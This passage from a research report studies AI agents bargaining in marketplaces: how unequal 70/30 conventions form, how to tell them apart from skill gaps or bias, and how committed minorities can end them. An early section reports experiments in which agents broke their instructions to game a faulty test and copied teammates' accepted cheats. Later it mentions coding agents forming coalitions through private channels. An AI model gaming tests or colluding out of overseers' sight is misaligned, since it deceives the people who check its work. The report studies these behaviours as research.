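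With the 11 strongest of the 15 OpenAI models, an individual's record outweighed its group's. Agents gave more to a generous outsider than to a stingy member of their own group. If this carried over to bargaining, other agents might stop expecting a green agent to accept 30 once they saw its record of refusing that amount.

### Conduct that spreads between linked agents

Agents also copy behavior that their instructions forbid. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six commercial models. The agents solved programming problems in which one automated test was wrong, so no correct program could pass it. Their instructions prohibited writing code tailored to the tests and required them to report any task they could not complete as specified. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams that shared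 a record of submissions, 94 percent of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid then placed 256 agents in networks where each could see the work of six neighbours but not whether it had been accepted or rejected. One planted agent cheated in every round. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

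The controlled comparisons are stronger evidence of copying than the network figures because they change only what an agent sees. When Vaid showed agents a record of the same cheat, nearly all copied it if it was marked as accepted, and most copied it even if it was marked as rejected. A published list of completed deals could have a similar effect in a marketplace, since every entry is a demand that someone accepted.

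Cheating is not a convention, though, because a cheat passes the faulty test whatever the other agents do, while a demand of 70 succeeds only against partners who demand 30. Cheating also stopped when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Within a single conversation, however, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. The behavior also depends on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

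### The missing experiment

In the naming game, every agent earns 100 points whichever letter the population adopts, so none has a reason to prefer another. Under a 70/30 convention, green agents would gain from a move to equal division, so they have a reason to test higher demands. This could make the convention more fragile than agreement on a letter. But if a higher demand fails, they lose the 30 points they were sure of, while an agent in a disputed naming game has no safe choice. A model's own tendency towards fairness could also prevent the convention from forming. We can't tell from the naming-game results which of these effects is strongest.

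As of December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment in which labelled populations of language-model agents learn to play the Nash demand game. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* includes the game, but its rules describe players without group labels. Chen's study has labels and history but no bargaining. Ashery and colleagues suggested unequal payoffs as a next step.

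The experiment would not be difficult to run:

1. Take 24 agents on one model, give 12 of them blue icons and 12 green icons at random, and tell each to earn as much as it can.
2. Record what single agents demand with empty memories, for each combination of icons.
3. Pair blue agents with green ones to play the 30/50/70 game, and show each agent how often its last ten partners made each demand.
4. Start some populations with empty memories and others with records of equal division, of blue agents getting 70 or of green agents getting 70.
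5. Repeat the runs with the icons hidden, and with the game described as an unfamiliar task, in case the model recognises it.

Flint and colleagues' shortcut would make long runs practical. There are only 286 possible sets of counts for up to ten past demands, so 572 prompts would cover both colours. The researchers would need a model whose output probabilities they can read, because the rare demands that end a convention might never appear in a sample of a few thousand answers.

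One of those prompts would show whether an agent weighs payoffs or replies to the most common demand, which the naming game can't show. Suppose three of a blue agent's last ten partners demanded 50 and the other seven demanded 30. The agent would demand 50 if it weighs payoffs and 70 if it replies to the most common demand.

Proving lock-in would take far more dealings than showing that a convention forms. If the chance of leaving a 70/30 split is the same in every period and no population leaves, then with 95 percent confidence that chance is below three divided by the total number of periods observed. Showing that the split is locked in over 1,000 periods, by Axtell and colleagues' standard of a 0.001 chance of leaving, would therefore take three million periods without an exit, for example 300 runs of 10,000 periods each.

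The populations that start without memories would show whether the favoured group depends on chance or on the model. If blue agents got 70 in about half of the unequal runs and green agents in the other half, early luck would have determined which group was favoured. If blue agents nearly always got 70, the model would be treating the colours differently, and its developer could look for the cause there. The populations with invented records would test lock-in directly. If they kept dividing 50/50, 70/30 or 30/70 according to their starting record, identical agents would be treating each other differently only because of their history.

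## Unequal deals between AI agents and how to tell whether a convention causes them

Language models rarely demand 70 percent, which is the best reason to doubt that AI agents will lock into 70/30 splits. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, 16 mostly small models played the Nash demand game against each other, and most of their average demands were between 32 and 51 percent. Anthropic's models demanded 32 to 41 percent, while OpenAI's newest models demanded more.

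A population that starts with habits like these may be so close to equal division that a biased convention never forms. But averages are weak evidence of this, because an agent that demands 70 from one group and 30 from another also averages 50, and the players in this game had no labels that would let them treat groups differently. A habit of asking for less than half also differs from a habit of splitting equally, because it lets the other side take more.

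### Generous offers and weak refusals

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) collects fifteen comparisons of models with people. They suggest that, in bargaining games, models make more equal offers than people do and reject fewer unfair ones. The lower rejection rate matters more for lock-in, because a biased convention lasts only while the disadvantaged side settles for 30.

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, measured both habits in six models. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The sums ranged from $10 to $10,000. Each model sometimes played for itself and sometimes advised a person, and it faced either a person or another AI. These are the averages over all versions:

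| Model | Share it offered | Lowest share it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

People typically offer 40 to 50 percent. Two of the models offered well over half, and the main reason given for such offers was often the risk of rejection. Mistral, for example, advised a person with $10 to keep $1 and give away $9. An agent that reasons this way gives up whatever seems necessary to get a deal, even if that leaves it with less than half.

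Four of the six models would accept less than 30 percent on average. If green agents ran on one of these, they would do little to resist a 70/30 convention, even if their own offers were fair. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, offered 44 percent but would accept 10. However, all the models except GPT-5 mini were small enough to run on a laptop, so stronger agents may behave differently.

The offers also depended heavily on the situation. Araujo and Uhlig estimate that Llama 3.3 70B offered about 92 percent of $10 when it played for itself against another AI, but only about 20 percent when it advised a person. Four of the models became less generous as the sum grew. A fairness test is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will bargain for a user unless it puts the agent in that role with realistic stakes.

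How well models bargain also depends on which models are paired. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) paired 23 models in every possible way for divide-a-dollar, another name for the Nash demand game. Each pair played five rounds, and after each round both players saw the other's demand and reasoning. Pairs whose internal representations of text were more alike earned more. The estimated difference between no similarity and full similarity was 14 to 30 percent of earnings, depending on which texts were used to compare the representations.

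A marketplace with many different models would then waste more surplus than one with copies of a single model, because paired demands would more often total more than the dollar or would leave more of it unclaimed. Demands that exceed the dollar could also weaken a biased convention, since refused demands lead favoured agents to ask for less. Earnings alone don't show how equally the pairs divided the dollar.

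### When a leaning towards equality is enough

The strength of a built-in leaning can be measured as a number of extra demands of 50 in an agent's memory. A blue agent that remembers ten green partners who all demanded 30 will demand 50 only if it expects more than 2/7 of demands to be 50, so the leaning must be worth at least five extra demands. If it is, blue agents start demanding 50, green agents notice and do the same, and the biased convention ends without any mutation.

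The same leaning is much too weak if the blue agent remembers 100 demands of 30, because changing its reply would then take 41 extra demands. A leaning toward fairness that protects a new marketplace, where agents have no memories yet, may therefore fail in an established one, where agents read long trading records.

A leaning could also be a preference rather than an expectation. A blue agent that was sure of getting 70 would ask for 50 only if it counted the inequality as a loss of more than 20 points. Developers could train agents to have such a preference, but users on the favoured side would have reason to tell their agents to ignore it.

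Even agents that aim for an equal split can keep an unequal convention going if they don't know the size of the surplus. In the folding bike example, the seller would accept as little as $40 and the buyer would pay up to $90, so the equal price is $65. But the buyer's agent doesn't know the seller's limit. If past sales have led it to expect that such sellers won't go below $60, it will think $75 is the halfway price. The seller then gets 70 percent of the gain in a deal that the buyer's agent considers fair, and the sale adds another $75 price to the record that later agents will read.

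Training can also lead agents to make deals that are far from equal, as it did with the buyer that Liu and colleagues trained to haggle. A model that imitates past deals can learn their unequal split.

Differences between developers create a further problem. Suppose a company's agents sometimes demand 30 percent and sometimes 50. Partners who learn this do best by demanding 70 when the agents' average demand is below about 36 percent. At an average of 32, a demand of 70 succeeds nine times in ten and earns 63 on average, while a demand of 50 always earns 50. At an average of 41, a demand of 70 succeeds less than half the time and earns only about 32. The range for Anthropic's models spans this threshold, so a modest difference in caution could determine whether other agents learn to take advantage of a company's users.

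In this example, training would cause the inequality at first. But if a later version of the model asked for 50 and its partners kept demanding 70 because of old records, the pattern would have become a convention, with the company's name serving as a label.

### Unequal deals among agents acting for real users

Project Deal shows how much results can differ when agents bargain for real people. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions and gave each agent $100 to spend.

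The market ran four times with the same users and goods. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each user had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. The users exchanged their belongings according to one of the all-Opus runs, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

In the mixed runs, users with Opus completed about two more deals each than users with Haiku. Across all four runs, Opus sellers earned $2.68 more, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less for the same item. These are sizeable amounts in a market where the median price was $12 and the mean about $20. When an Opus seller met a Haiku buyer, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both sides had Opus. An Opus agent sold one broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for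 $38.

The users hardly noticed the gap between the models. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus agents' deals 4.05 on average and Haiku agents' deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that chance could easily explain. An operator that waited for complaints could therefore miss a large and regular gap.

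Telling an agent to bargain hard did not help much either. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. Aggressive buyers paid no less than others. This was a friendly market among colleagues, so instructions may matter more where agents face companies trying to maximise profit.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated negotiations in which nine models bargained over real electronics, vehicles and homes. The buyer's agent had a budget and was told to get the lowest price, while the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost and tried to maximise profit. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest negotiator overall and GPT-3.5 the weakest. As a seller, GPT-4.1 made 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5. In a separate test of one model family, larger versions got better deals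 as both buyers and sellers.

The seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, switching the buyer's model changed the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, switching the seller's model changed it by up to 14.9 points. According to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), buyers with weaker agents paid about 2 percent more than they would have if both agents had been equally strong, while sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14 percent of their profit.

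Some of the differences came from the buyer's budget rather than the choice of model. Buyers' agents with larger budgets settled sooner and got smaller discounts on the same products, although they were instructed to get the lowest price and avoid revealing the budget. Richer users could therefore pay more than poorer users even if both groups had identical agents and there was no convention between them.

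Response speed can have a similar effect. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's simulated market, in which agents for up to 100 customers looked for suitable businesses among 300. When a search tool gave each agent the three best matches, the best models came close to the highest possible benefit for customers. But all the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so answering quickly was 10 to 30 times as advantageous as offering better quality.

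In the restaurant version, raising the number of search results from three to 100 reduced the total benefit to customers by 44 percent with GPT-5 (set to do little reasoning) and by 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small share of the businesses in their search results. Other offers strengthen a buyer's position only if the buyer's agent looks for them, so an agent that takes the first proposal bargains as if it had no alternative.

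A group's total gain also doesn't show how its agents bargained. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) compared 216 people with several language models and with Bayesian agents, which are programs that bargain by calculating probabilities. People and language models achieved about the same total gain within their groups. But the language models mostly made concessions that other models accepted, while people made proposals in line with fairness norms and were rejected more often. The Bayesian agents gained the most, with aggressive proposals that often failed.

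Frequent concessions would help a biased convention last, since favoured agents would meet few refusals.

### What people expect, and what agents do today

People mostly hold a model that divides money for someone to the same standard of fairness as a person. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) surveyed 2,658 people in Britain and the United States for *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*. Participants rated how appropriate various decisions were and could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer, so the ratings reflect what people think others approve of.

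In the first experiment, one person divided £10, either directly or through a language model, with another person who could not refuse. People judged an equal split the most appropriate choice in both cases. But they judged eight of the 11 possible divisions, including the equal one, less appropriate when a model made them. On a scale from −1 to 1, ratings were about 0.2 lower with a model for divisions that gave the other person £4 or £5.

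The second experiment used the ultimatum game. People considered it about as appropriate for a model to reject an offer on a user's behalf as for the user to do so, so an agent that rejected an offer of 30 percent would not violate most people's expectations. They also considered rejection more appropriate when a model had made the offer, though mainly when the offer gave the recipient more than half, so an overgenerous agent may not earn its user much goodwill.

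These participants could see exactly how the money was divided. Users of a marketplace usually see only a price, and the ratings in Project Deal suggest that they can't judge the division from the price.

As of late 2026, widely used commercial agents mainly shop and answer customers' questions. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* mentions Perplexity's assistant, which makes purchases, and Amazon's Rufus, which has hundreds of millions of active customers. PYMNTS reported that some companies also use agents to negotiate supplier contracts. In October 2025, Bansal and colleagues wrote that existing commercial agents represented people on one side of a market, on the assumption that the other side had no agent. Markets with agents on both sides were still emerging in 2026.

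An agent that buys at a listed price has no surplus to bargain over. Lock-in requires agents to bargain repeatedly with each other and learn from earlier deals. Published evidence of agents bargaining with each other still comes mainly from experiments.

### Four causes and five tests

Suppose an operator finds that users with green icons get about 30 percent of the gain in most deals with users who have blue icons. There are four likely causes:

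- **Skill:** blue users have agents that run on better models.
- **Outside options:** blue users have more or better offers elsewhere.
- **Training bias:** the models treat the two colours differently even without any record of past deals.
- **Convention:** agents on both sides expect green users to get 30 because of earlier deals.

The operator can tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time. The table shows how each change would affect the blue users' advantage if there were only one cause.

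| Test | Skill | Outside options | Training bias | Convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the models | Passes to green users | Stays | Stays if both models have the bias | Stays |
| Equalise the alternatives | Stays | Disappears | Stays | Stays |
| Clear the memory | Stays | Stays | Stays | Disappears, at least at first |
| Swap the labels | Stays with the same users | Stays with the same users | Moves with the blue icon | Moves with the blue icon |
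| Restart from the opposite history | Returns | Returns | Returns if the bias is strong | Passes to green users |

The operator swaps the models used by green users' and blue users' agents but leaves each side's trading records in place. If both sides already use the same model with similar instructions, a difference in model skill can't explain the gap. Agents should not see which model their partner uses during this test, because the model's name could serve as a label.

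Outside options are harder to equalise in a live market, where the operator doesn't control who else makes an offer. The operator can instead run test deals with no other offers and with fixed limits, such as the bike's $40 and $90. If blue sellers still get $75 from green buyers, and green sellers get only $55 from blue buyers, outside options are not the cause. The budgets must also match, given what Zhu and colleagues found about agents with more to spend.

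Clearing the memory means removing past deals from both the agents' notes and the text they read before bargaining. Agents with no expectations about the other side do best by demanding 50, so equal division should replace a convention, though a new one could form later. If a developer has retrained the model on the old deals, the operator needs a version from before that.

Swapping the labels separates causes tied to the users from causes tied to the icons. It works best when agents rely on a shared record that lists deals by colour. If they rely on private memories, the result can be confusing. A formerly blue agent remembers equal splits with blue partners, so it demands 50 when it meets a formerly green agent that now has a blue icon. The formerly green agent remembers equal splits with green partners, so it also demands 50. The inequality between the groups disappears at once, but formerly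 blue agents now see green icons on each other, so they both demand 70 and get nothing.

The last test gives new agents an invented record in which green users got 70. If green users then keep getting 70, history is the cause. Populations that start with empty memories help to detect a training bias, because if ten of them became unequal by chance alone, all ten would favour blue only about once in a thousand tries.

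The two causes can also work together, since a weak training bias may determine which convention forms and history may then keep it in place. In that case, populations with empty memories would tend to favour blue, but a population that started with a record favouring green could continue to favour green, just as groups in De Marzo and colleagues' study sometimes kept opinions their members leaned against.

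Unlike the other three causes, a convention depends on history and can survive when both sides are equally able and have equal alternatives. Showing that it is locked in requires an estimate of how long the population would take to leave it, in addition to these tests.

### What caused the gap in Project Deal

Anthropic in effect ran the first test by assigning models at random. In the two mixed runs, 44 items sold both times, with an Opus seller in one run and a Haiku seller in the other. The Opus sellers got $3.64 more on average. The item, its owner and the owner's instructions were the same, so the advantage depended on which model was selling.

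The comparison also held many of the alternatives constant by giving users the same goods, budgets and price limits in every run, but it did not fix the number of rival offers. An Opus agent listed a lab-grown ruby for $60, and several interested buyers pushed the price up to $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35. Part of Opus's advantage may therefore come from finding or attracting better alternatives. Anthropic acknowledges that its estimates could overstate the effect of bargaining if Opus agents found better opportunities. Finding them is also a skill, but an operator that wanted to measure bargaining alone would have to give every seller the same number of buyers.

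The gap probably reflects a difference in model skill rather than a convention. The agents had almost no history from which a convention could form, since the runs were independent and an agent took part in only five or six deals per run on average. The published exchanges identify agents by their users' names, so other agents had no obvious way to recognise those running on Haiku as a group. Bias for or against particular users is also an unlikely cause, because models were assigned at random and the same person could have either one.

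A longer-running market could turn that gap into a convention if it kept a public record of each user's deals. Users who started with Haiku would have records of selling cheaply and paying too much, and other agents would learn to demand more from them. If these users later switched to Opus, their partners might still demand more because of the old record.

An operator could check for this by upgrading all the Haiku users at once and clearing the records of a randomly chosen half. If both halves caught up with the other users, the difference in skill alone would have caused the inequality. If only those with cleared records caught up, the difference in skill would have started the inequality and history would be sustaining it.

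## Escape through agents that refuse the unequal share

If history alone keeps green agents at 30, some of them can end the inequality by always demanding 50. Once demands of 50 make up more than 2/7 of the green demands that blue agents remember, blue agents lower their own demand to 50, and the other green agents then raise theirs to 50.

Committed agents make the same demand whatever the others do. Their demands don't have to coincide by chance, as mutations do, but someone has to bear the losses from the deals they miss.

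### What holding out costs

A committed green agent loses 30 points for each refused deal, and earns 20 more points per deal than before once blue agents have given way. An agent that has lost *T* deals is 30*T* points behind, so it needs 1.5*T* later deals to make up the loss, or six deals if it lost four.

Some users will never trade enough to recover from the deals their agents lose by refusing an unequal share. An agent in Project Deal made only five or six deals per run, enough to recover from two lost deals but not three, whereas an agent that trades all day could recover from hundreds.

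Suppose 50 blue and 50 green agents meet at random, each blue agent remembers ten demands, and 15 green agents always demand 50. Each blue agent has to meet at least three demands of 50 before it lowers its own demand, so these 15 agents lose about 150 deals in total, or ten deals and 300 points each. Each then needs 15 deals at the equal split to recover. The other 35 green agents lose nothing and gain as much from every later deal. If blue agents remember 20 demands, each has to meet six demands of 50, and the loss doubles.

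Every green user would therefore prefer that other users' agents do the refusing. One more agent's refusals change nothing if too few others refuse, and they are unnecessary if enough already do. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change*, a review of research on norms, makes the more general point that those who change early are often worse off for it, even when everyone has reason to want the change.

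Drivers for DoorDash, a food delivery platform, have faced this problem. Two drivers in Pennsylvania noticed that when one driver declined an order, the platform offered it to another for slightly more money. BNN Bloomberg (2021) reports that in October 2019 they started #DeclineNow, a group that urged drivers to reject any delivery that paid less than $7, when the minimum was $3. A driver who declines an order gets nothing for it, and whoever accepts it next gets the higher pay.

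Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) modeled the campaign mathematically in *Decline Now*. They note that refusing raises pay overall but that each driver risks missing out on orders. In their model, refusal also works less well when there are more surplus drivers. The same would be true for AI agents. The demand game assumes that a blue agent loses the whole deal when a green agent refuses, but if the blue agent can immediately find another green agent that accepts 30, it loses very little and has little reason to change.

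A large user can solve the problem alone. If one firm ran all 15 committed agents in the example, it would lose about 4,500 points and recover them after 225 deals at the equal split. Other green users would benefit without sharing the loss, but that would not matter to the firm.

### Why it helps to hold out together

A committed agent has more effect if its partners also meet other committed agents. Suppose each blue agent deals only with six green neighbours. If one of them is committed, demanding 70 still earns the blue agent about 58 on average, so it keeps demanding 70. If two are committed, the average falls to about 47, and the blue agent switches to demanding 50.

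Ten committed agents, each with six blue partners, have 60 links to blue agents. If every link leads to a different blue agent, the committed agents reach 60 and convert none. They reach only 30 if each of those blue agents is linked to two of them, but they convert all 30.

When agents share partners, they also have less reason to leave the refusing to others. The blue agents that give way are fixed neighbours that the committed agent will meet again, whereas in a large mixed market its refusals mostly benefit strangers. If it has six blue partners, accepting 30 from each brings 180 points. Once four of them have switched, holding out for 50 brings 200 points and becomes its best reply.

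This works only if blue agents have few partners too. A retailer's agent that deals with 100 shoppers' agents needs to meet 29 that refuse the unequal share, even if each shopper deals with only two retailers.

### When a larger group is worse off

Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2024), in *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions*, studied a game in which rich and poor agents choose between an equal and an unequal contract. Members of the poorer group refuse the unequal terms intentionally but independently of each other, so the convention changes only when enough of them happen to refuse at once.

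With the shares used here, the unequal contract gives the rich agent 70 and the poor agent 30, and the equal contract gives each agent 50. A rich agent gives up the unequal contract when more than 7/12 of poor agents refuse it. This threshold is much higher than the 2/7 in the demand game, where a blue agent that asks for 50 gets it from everyone. Here, a rich agent that switches to the equal contract gets nothing from poor agents who still name the unequal one. Poor agents give up the equal contract when more than 5/8 of rich agents refuse it.

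If the groups are equally large, the equal contract is slightly harder to upset, so it lasts in the long run. But intentional deviations favour the smaller group, as they did in the game with three contracts. If all deviations are intentional, Hwang, Naidu and Bowles's formula implies that the unequal contract lasts once there are more than about 107 poor agents for every 100 rich ones. In the demand game, where the thresholds are 2/7 and 2/5, the same reasoning gives 140 for every 100. With 100 blue and 100 green agents, it takes 29 green agents to end inequality and 40 blue agents to end equality. With 150 green agents, it takes 43 green agents to end inequality and 40 blue agents to end equality.

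This follows from chance and, as Hwang, Naidu and Bowles stress, has nothing to do with members of large groups leaving the effort to others. If each green agent demands 50 a tenth of the time, at least two agents in a group of seven do so together about 15 percent of the time. In a group of 70, at least 20 agents, the same share, do so together about once in 90,000 tries.

A group whose agents deviate less often is at the same disadvantage as a larger group. Developers could accidentally create this disadvantage by training the agents that most green users rely on to accept any deal that is better than no deal. Green agents would then almost never try demanding more, while blue agents might still test whether green agents would accept less.

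In a version of the model with neighbours, rich agents and small villages of poor agents alternate around a ring, and each rich agent deals with the two villages next to it. With two poor agents per village and the 70/30 contract, three poor agents have to refuse together before a rich agent gives way. Equal division in a village can end if only the two rich agents beside it deviate, and the unequal contract can then spread around the ring one further deviation at a time. The unequal contract can therefore last when poor agents have mostly local contacts and rich agents have wider ones.

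Scattered refusals have sometimes failed for centuries. *The Evolution of Egalitarian Sociolinguistic Conventions* (Naidu, Hwang and Bowles, 2017) studies languages such as French, in which speakers can mark a superior's status by choosing "vous" over "tu". Such unequal forms of address lasted at least 500 years in many Indo-European languages, although people repeatedly challenged them.

### How many committed agents it takes

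The smallest share of committed agents that can overturn a convention is its critical mass. Most experiments measure it in the naming game.

The best-known estimate of how many dissenters it takes to overturn a convention comes from an experiment with people. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) put 194 participants into ten online groups of 20 to 30. Participants were paired and shown a picture of a face to name. They gained money if their names matched and lost some if they didn't. After each group had settled on a name, the researchers added people who always used a different one.

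In the five groups where this minority made up less than 25 percent, an average of only 6 percent of the other participants used the new name by the end. In the five groups where it made up 25 to 31 percent, most of the others switched. The largest minority that failed was 21 percent and the smallest that succeeded was 25 percent. In one pair of groups, adding a single person to the minority was enough for it to succeed. Centola and colleagues do not expect the critical mass to be 25 percent in every setting. In their model, for example, it rises with the number of past interactions that people remember.

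In the demand game too, the share of green agents that must hold out depends on how long blue agents' memories are. If they are very long, the share is about 29 percent. With a memory of ten, some blue agents will by chance remember three demands of 50 even when fewer green agents hold out. A rough calculation, which treats each agent's memory as an independent random sample, suggests that about 19 percent is then enough in a large population.

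Among language-model agents, the critical mass varies far more than it did among people. Ashery and colleagues started populations in full agreement on one of two letters and then added agents committed to the other. Depending on the model and the letter, the critical mass ranged from 2 to 67 percent. A letter that the population tended to choose anyway took more committed agents to overturn.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* includes a similar test of small open models, with committed minorities of 10 to 40 percent in populations of 24:

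| Result | Number of models |
|---|---|
| The convention fell to a minority of 20 percent | 2 |
| It fell to a minority of 30 or 40 percent | 5 |
| It survived every minority up to 40 percent | 2 |
| No convention formed | 2 |
| Not tested | 1 |

Even for one model, the critical mass can depend on the direction of change. In Flint, Aiello and colleagues' *Indirect tipping* (2026), a minority of 3 percent could move a population of DeepSeek agents from one word to another, but moving it back took more than 63 percent. Detours through a third word sometimes required a smaller minority at each step, or made an otherwise impossible change possible, but fewer than 10 percent of the detours through one extra word reduced the total number of committed agents across both steps.

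If agents can also demand 40 and 60, moving from 70/30 to 50/50 by way of 60/40 could make escape easier. Blue agents drop their demand from 70 to 60 once more than 1/7 of the demands they meet are 40s, and from 60 to 50 once more than 1/6 are 50s. At most about 17 percent of green agents have to hold out at any one time, instead of the 29 percent needed to move directly to 50/50. But the two shares add up to 31 percent, so slightly more agents would have to take part if different ones held out at each step. The population might also stop at 60/40, which is harder to displace than 70/30 when agents bargain with their neighbours.

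### Where the committed agents are

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) measured critical mass in networks of 10,000 agents. They reused the choice probabilities and word pairs from Flint and colleagues' study of group size. In their most uneven network, most agents had a few neighbours, while a few hubs had dozens.

The first two columns below give their results for this network. The last column is a rough calculation from the number of neighbours each kind of agent had.

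| Position of the committed agents | Median share of agents needed | Their share of all interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 3% | About 16% |
| Random agents | 16% | About 16% |
| Least-connected agents | 35% | About 17% |

An attacker who controls the hubs thus needs about a sixth as many agents as one who controls random agents. But in both cases the committed agents take part in nearly the same share of interactions. If this carried over to bargaining, using hubs would reduce the number of agents that have to hold out but not the number of deals they lose, so all the losses would fall on a few busy users.

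For most models, conventions were also easier to overturn on networks than in fully mixed populations. With randomly placed committed agents, the median critical mass for overturning Phi-4 agents' stronger word fell from 29 percent when any agent could meet any other to 13 percent when each agent had four neighbours. But for Llama 3.1, it rose from 24 to 31 percent. An operator therefore can't rely on a test with a fully mixed population to show how robust a convention will be in its marketplace.

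### Why these thresholds may not apply to unequal shares

In the naming game, agents who adopt the new word earn as much as before once the others have switched, whereas a blue agent that gives way in the demand game will earn 20 less per deal than it did under the old convention. An agent that makes its best reply to past demands ignores this loss, but one that plans ahead might keep demanding 70 until the green agents give up.

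Blue agents would lose much less by resisting than committed green agents do. Suppose a third of green agents hold out. A blue agent that keeps demanding 70 averages about 47, only 3 points less than it would get by demanding 50, while a committed green agent loses 30 in every deal with a blue agent that resists. The winning side gains 20 per deal. A blue agent that resists for *T* deals therefore recovers its losses after *T*/6 later deals, compared with 1.5*T* for a green agent. Their losses per deal become equal only when five in seven green agents hold out.

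Blue users could also tell their agents never to accept less than 70. If more than 2/5 of blue agents follow this instruction, the other green agents still do best by demanding 30, no matter how many other blue agents accept less.

The percentages also have different bases. Critical masses in the naming game are shares of the whole population, while the demand-game threshold is a share of the green agents, since only they have a reason to hold out for 50. With groups of equal size, a threshold of 2/7 of the green agents (29 percent) is only 1/7 of the population (14 percent), so the 29 percent is not directly comparable with the 25 percent that Centola and colleagues found.

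Labels can affect how people respond to pressure for change even when they don't affect payoffs. Ehret, Constantino and colleagues (2022), in *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, ran a coordination experiment around the 2020 US elections. Once participants had established a norm, the researchers changed the conditions to favour a new one. Groups whose options had neutral labels moved to the new norm quickly. Replacing these labels with partisan political images strongly hindered the change, although the incentives were the same. Chen's experiments suggest that language models can also favour their own group after seeing others do so. Naming games without group labels may therefore miss an important source of resistance.

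The critical mass of 2/7 is a prediction for agents that make best replies, and no one has yet measured the critical mass among language-model agents in the demand game. The naming-game figures mainly show how much real models can differ from one another.

### The same method can create a biased convention

Committed agents can also end an equal split. If enough blue agents always demand 70 from green ones, green agents will start to demand 30. This takes more agents and costs them more, but not enough to rule it out:

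| | Green agents demand 50 to end a 70/30 split | Blue agents demand 70 to end an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group needed | 2/7 (29%) | 2/5 (40%) |
| Loss per refused deal | 30 | 50 |
| Gain per later deal | 20 | 20 |
| Later deals needed after *T* refusals | 1.5*T* | 2.5*T* |

A company with many agents and enough money could treat the lost deals as an investment. Ashery and colleagues warn that someone could exploit tipping points for social control, and Flint and colleagues describe them as an attack surface. A minority can also impose its preference on a majority. In a simulation from *Conditions for the Emergence of Shared Norms in Populations with Incompatible Preferences*, 80 percent of the population preferred one behaviour, but the other 20 percent established their own preference as the norm when they started out strongly committed and the majority did not.

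A marketplace operator could stop both kinds of campaign by blocking every agent with a fixed demand. It could instead check whether an agent's demands depend on its partner's label. An agent that demands 50 from everyone would pass this check, while one that demands 70 from green agents but 50 from blue ones would fail. The check would miss an agent that demands 70 from everyone, but that agent would also lose its deals with other blue agents as long as they keep demanding 50, which makes the campaign more expensive.

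### When holding out together may be illegal

If competing firms agree that their agents will all hold out for the same share, a court might treat the agreement as price-fixing. The US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. According to *Designing Individualized Policy and Technology Interventions to Improve Gig Work Conditions* (2023), federal antitrust law is already the main legal obstacle to collective bargaining by gig workers. Most of them are independent contractors rather than employees, so courts can treat their joint action as an illegal cartel. *Navigating Multi-Stakeholder Incentives and Preferences* (2023) also lists antitrust law among the barriers to collective action by gig workers, along with their fear of losing a competitive advantage.

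Firms whose agents jointly demanded half would have a similar problem, and wanting only an equal share might not protect them. Agents might reach such an agreement by themselves, since some coding agents in *SCARCE* formed coalitions through private channels. It is less clear how courts would treat firms that never communicated but bought agents from a vendor that gave every agent the same minimum demand.

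*Designing Individualized Policy and Technology Interventions* argues that gig workers should be exempt from antitrust law. It suggests creating a new legal category of worker, reclassifying gig workers as employees, or granting exemptions case by case. The first two options apply only to workers, so they would not help firms that buy and sell through AI agents.

A firm that decides by itself to refuse 30 percent runs less legal risk than firms that agree to refuse it together, because the prohibition concerns agreements between separate parties. But if many small firms decide separately, Hwang, Naidu and Bowles's model applies, and the convention changes only when enough of them happen to refuse at the same time. A firm that makes a large share of the disadvantaged side's deals can avoid both problems, since it needs nobody's agreement and can recover the cost of refusing from its own later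 deals.

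## Changing labels, partners, memory or rules to end an unequal convention

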